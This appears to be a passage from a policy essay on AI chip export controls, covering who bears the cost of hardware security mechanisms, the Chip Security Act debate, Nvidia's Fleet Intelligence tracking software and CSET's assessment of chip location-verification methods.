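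A defense ministry might be more willing than a commercial developer to use a sealed enclosure. In a classified data center on the ground, weight hardly matters, and the ministry may value secrecy more than the last 10% of speed. On an aircraft, the extra cooling equipment could rule the enclosure out.

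## Who wants the protection, and who pays for it?

A defense ministry that accepts a slower or heavier chip in exchange for security benefits from that security itself. In AI compute governance, the regulator gets the security, while the chip's owner loses speed and its designer may lose the sale.

### The Pentagon as a small customer

The Pentagon wants secure chips and will pay extra for them, but it buys too few to dictate terms. An order for 10,000 large custom chips would fill about 170 wafers. TSMC's biggest plants each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the order is little more than an hour of one plant's output. A foundry has little commercial reason to change its procedures or open its records for an order that small.

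The Defense Production Act lets the US government put military orders ahead of a company's other work, but that priority doesn't make a factory more secure, and the law doesn't apply to a foundry in Taiwan. The Pentagon therefore has to rely on subsidies, such as those behind Secure Enclave, and hope that suppliers will sell security features because other customers want them too.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work based on that hope. In 2020 it chose teams for Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, a program to build security into the software that engineers use to design chips. The engineer decides how much chip area, power and speed to give up, and the software adds protective circuits within those limits. A company that makes internet routers might want such circuits to keep out counterfeiters and hackers. The Pentagon could then buy chips that already have them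 without a special order.

An AI regulator buys hardly any chips, but it can withhold export licenses. Nvidia needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship its best chips to many countries. The regulator can therefore compel some of the cooperation that the Pentagon has to pay for. The designer will still cooperate reluctantly, because it could lose far more in sales than it spends on the parts. Suppose it sells a million chips at $25,000 each. Adding a $5 security block to every chip costs $5 million, but if the block drives away 1% of the buyers, the designer loses $250 million in sales.

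### Flaws, faults and false alarms

If a ministry's engineers find a weakness in a chip, they want the supplier to fix it and will install the fix, but an owner who finds a way around a permit check has an incentive to keep it secret. The regulator could offer a reward to anyone else who finds one. A $5 million reward, spread over 10 million chips a year, would cost 50 cents per chip. But someone with 10,000 smuggled chips, worth $250 million if they ran and almost nothing if they didn't, could outbid it. The reward would work mainly on researchers and employees who wouldn't sell to a smuggler anyway.

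The designer has mixed motives too. Publishing a flaw alerts every evader to it, and the fix does nothing for the customers who have to install it. The designer could bundle the fix with updates that owners want, but this can backfire. In 2016, firmware that HP had sent out earlier made its printers start rejecting other companies' ink cartridges. HP apologized and offered a version without the block, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that customers would learn to distrust updates, including security updates. Owners of AI chips might come to distrust updates for the same reason.

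A chip's owner will complain within minutes if a permit check wrongly stops the chip, but may never mention a meter that stops counting while the chip keeps running. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore conclude that its mechanisms were too strict, even if most of the faulty ones were too lenient. To find the lenient ones, it would have to test chips that nobody had complained about.

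A defense ministry suffers from both kinds of error, so it can weigh one against the other. It wastes money when a sound chip fails a check, and it may lose an aircraft when a sabotaged one passes. In AI governance, the owner loses computing time to a false alarm and the designer may have to replace the chip under warranty, while most of the harm from a missed violation falls on the public. A designer left to choose the sensitivity of the tamper sensors will therefore tend to set it too low.

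### The dispute in Washington

American companies and lawmakers have been arguing about who should bear these costs since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, acceptable mechanisms under the original bill could include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

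China reacted before Congress had acted on the American tracking proposals. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had back doors. Nvidia said the chip had none. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against back doors and kill switches. He said that a built-in control gives hackers and hostile governments something to attack, and pointed to the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to tools like a phone's remote wipe, which the owner chooses to turn on.

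The argument is sound against permits, since a hacker who took over the permit issuer might shut down many data centers at once. It is much weaker against a location check, which doesn't turn anything off. But a proposal alone had made a major customer's government suspicious, so Nvidia had reason to worry about lost sales.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill, calling its tracking mandates untested and possibly infeasible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that month with longer deadlines than the original. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the change but gives no evidence. The text Rehman quotes also requires protection only "to the maximum extent practicable," with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so a designer may have to do less if it says that less is feasible.

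Supporters have commercial interests as well. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and make location verification a core part of export policy, and GeoComply sells location verification.

On November 12, 2026, Representative Bill Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America, he recalled Nvidia's staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. The account is one cosponsor's memory of unwritten conversations. It may not contradict the SIA, because the bill would also accept inspections or company assurances, and Nvidia's staff may have had an easier option in mind than the trade group did.

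Still, the incentives make the account plausible. A defense contractor wins business by saying it can do something difficult, while a chip designer that says so in public risks being required to do it. Officials who have learned to discount contractors' optimism would need to discount designers' pessimism, and they would need their own engineers to do that. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified license before it could connect.

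On November 30, while Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that month that Nvidia was also requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

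The software covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. It also reports that signed attestations work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is free and open source. An owner worried about spying can therefore read the program's code, though not the firmware underneath it.

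On December 3 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that the company had complied with export controls. In the opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could keep sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott distrusted the supplier, as a defense ministry would, but he suspected it of putting sales ahead of security rather than of sabotage.

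Scott had backed the three chip bills the same day, for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defense bill. The three bills are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

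As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text but expected to within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill. Chip provisions have been dropped before. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia now says it has always supported first access for customers in the United States and allied countries.

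Nvidia also has less to lose in China than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips but has told investors to expect nothing more from China. Its remaining worry is about buyers in other countries.

### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses what the government would get from location checks in return for their cost. It covers on-site, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation (including satellite positioning, clues from the surrounding network, and signal timing). It judges each method by whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and how easily the regulator can repeat it.

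Only on-site inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, an owner could feed false signals to a satellite receiver or stage a video.

CSET describes the cost of signal timing as "feasible but non-trivial." The landmark servers are cheap, but somebody must also develop the software, keep a register of where each chip belongs, and investigate when one turns up elsewhere. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two acceptable methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that on-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. The result is strong within the model, but every run shares the model's assumptions, and no government has yet tried signal timing at scale.

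Location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Most American-designed chips sold abroad never pass through the United States, and each may go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, so customs officers have few chances to catch one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Regular location checks could have flagged smuggling like that while it was still going on. Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

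A lead is also useful only if someone follows it up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. If Congress requires tracking without funding investigators, designers and owners will pay to produce leads that sit in a queue.

Location checks have limits that more money won't remove. Voltgrid News, drawing on another outlet's account of CSET's work, reports that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made a similar argument in 2025. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is convincing for rented chips, which BIS addressed with separate rules in November 2026, but it matters much less for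 chips that smugglers carry into China. The article also claims that tracking isn't feasible at scale, which looks weaker now that CSET has judged it affordable and Nvidia has made a version of it compulsory for some customers.

CSET wants BIS to let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a test period whether to mandate one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for tracking where each chip should be, and a certified third party to run the servers. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that last condition because Nvidia runs the service. If a large customer's chips started responding from the wrong country, Nvidia would be the first to know and could lose a sale by reporting it.

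### Giving owners a reason to want it

Wider export permission is the most direct way to change an owner's mind. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the extra compliance work was a hurdle for honest customers. But he said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped win approval.

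A smuggler would make the same promise, so the reward should depend on how well the mechanism has held up in tests. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could put in place within about a year, and a license could require several of them together. But most AI computing power goes to the United States, where buyers don't need export permission, so it is worth nothing to them.

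Theft protection could appeal to American owners too. After Apple added a lock in 2013 that made stolen iPhones hard to reuse, iPhone thefts fell 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York within a year, according to figures that officials released in 2015. Officials credited the lock, though other causes may have contributed. An AI chip that stopped working once stolen would also be a less attractive target. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* names counterfeiting as another reason for the growing interest in location checks, and counterfeiting directly harms honest buyers.

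However, an iPhone's owner can turn the lock off. An owner selling chips to a smuggler would also turn off the lock, unless doing so required the regulator's agreement too. Owners might pay for a lock they control, but they would see little reason to pay for one that gives the regulator a veto over unlocking.

AI developers have another reason to want secure hardware: protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Tamper-proof enclosures and confidential computing help prevent this, so a developer might pay for hardware that a regulator could also use. Most of the expensive engineering serves both purposes, but the developer may not want the hardware to report the size of its training runs to a government.

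A designer could spare most buyers by putting mechanisms only in chips for countries with a high risk of diversion. Nvidia used a limit to segment its market for its own benefit in 2021, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards and began selling separate processors to miners. But most chips in the world would then have no mechanism, and smugglers would look for those. A designer could instead put the mechanism in every chip and switch it on according to the destination, but domestic buyers might not trust a dormant control in their chips.

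Public funding can cover the cost of added security hardware, but it can hardly compensate chip owners for lost speed. Adding a $5 security block to each of 10 million chips a year would cost $50 million, which is small beside the $3 billion set aside for Secure Enclave. Compensating owners for a 2% slowdown would cost about $5 billion. Governments would get more for their money by paying for rewards, independent testing and BIS investigators.

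A legal mandate would keep a designer from losing customers to a domestic rival that left the mechanism out. Foreign buyers could still turn to a foreign designer, and how many would do so depends on the quality and supply of the alternatives. A mandate also works better when the designer has no say in what counts as feasible, and the wording that Rehman quotes is weak on this point.

### Selling security to a customer who doesn't want it

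DARPA's approach relies on customers choosing the add-on because it protects them. On AI chips, this could work for theft locks, model weight protection and counterfeit checks. It would fail for an optional permit check, because companies with nothing to hide would buy it while the owners a regulator worries about would leave it off.

A regulator can give customers a reason to accept the add-on by making it a condition of something they want, as Nvidia does with partner status and as Rudometkin hopes BIS will do with licenses. These customers will install whatever passes the test and have no reason to care whether it works. A ministry that bought a useless security feature would complain to the supplier, but here the regulator has to find out for itself whether the mechanism works.
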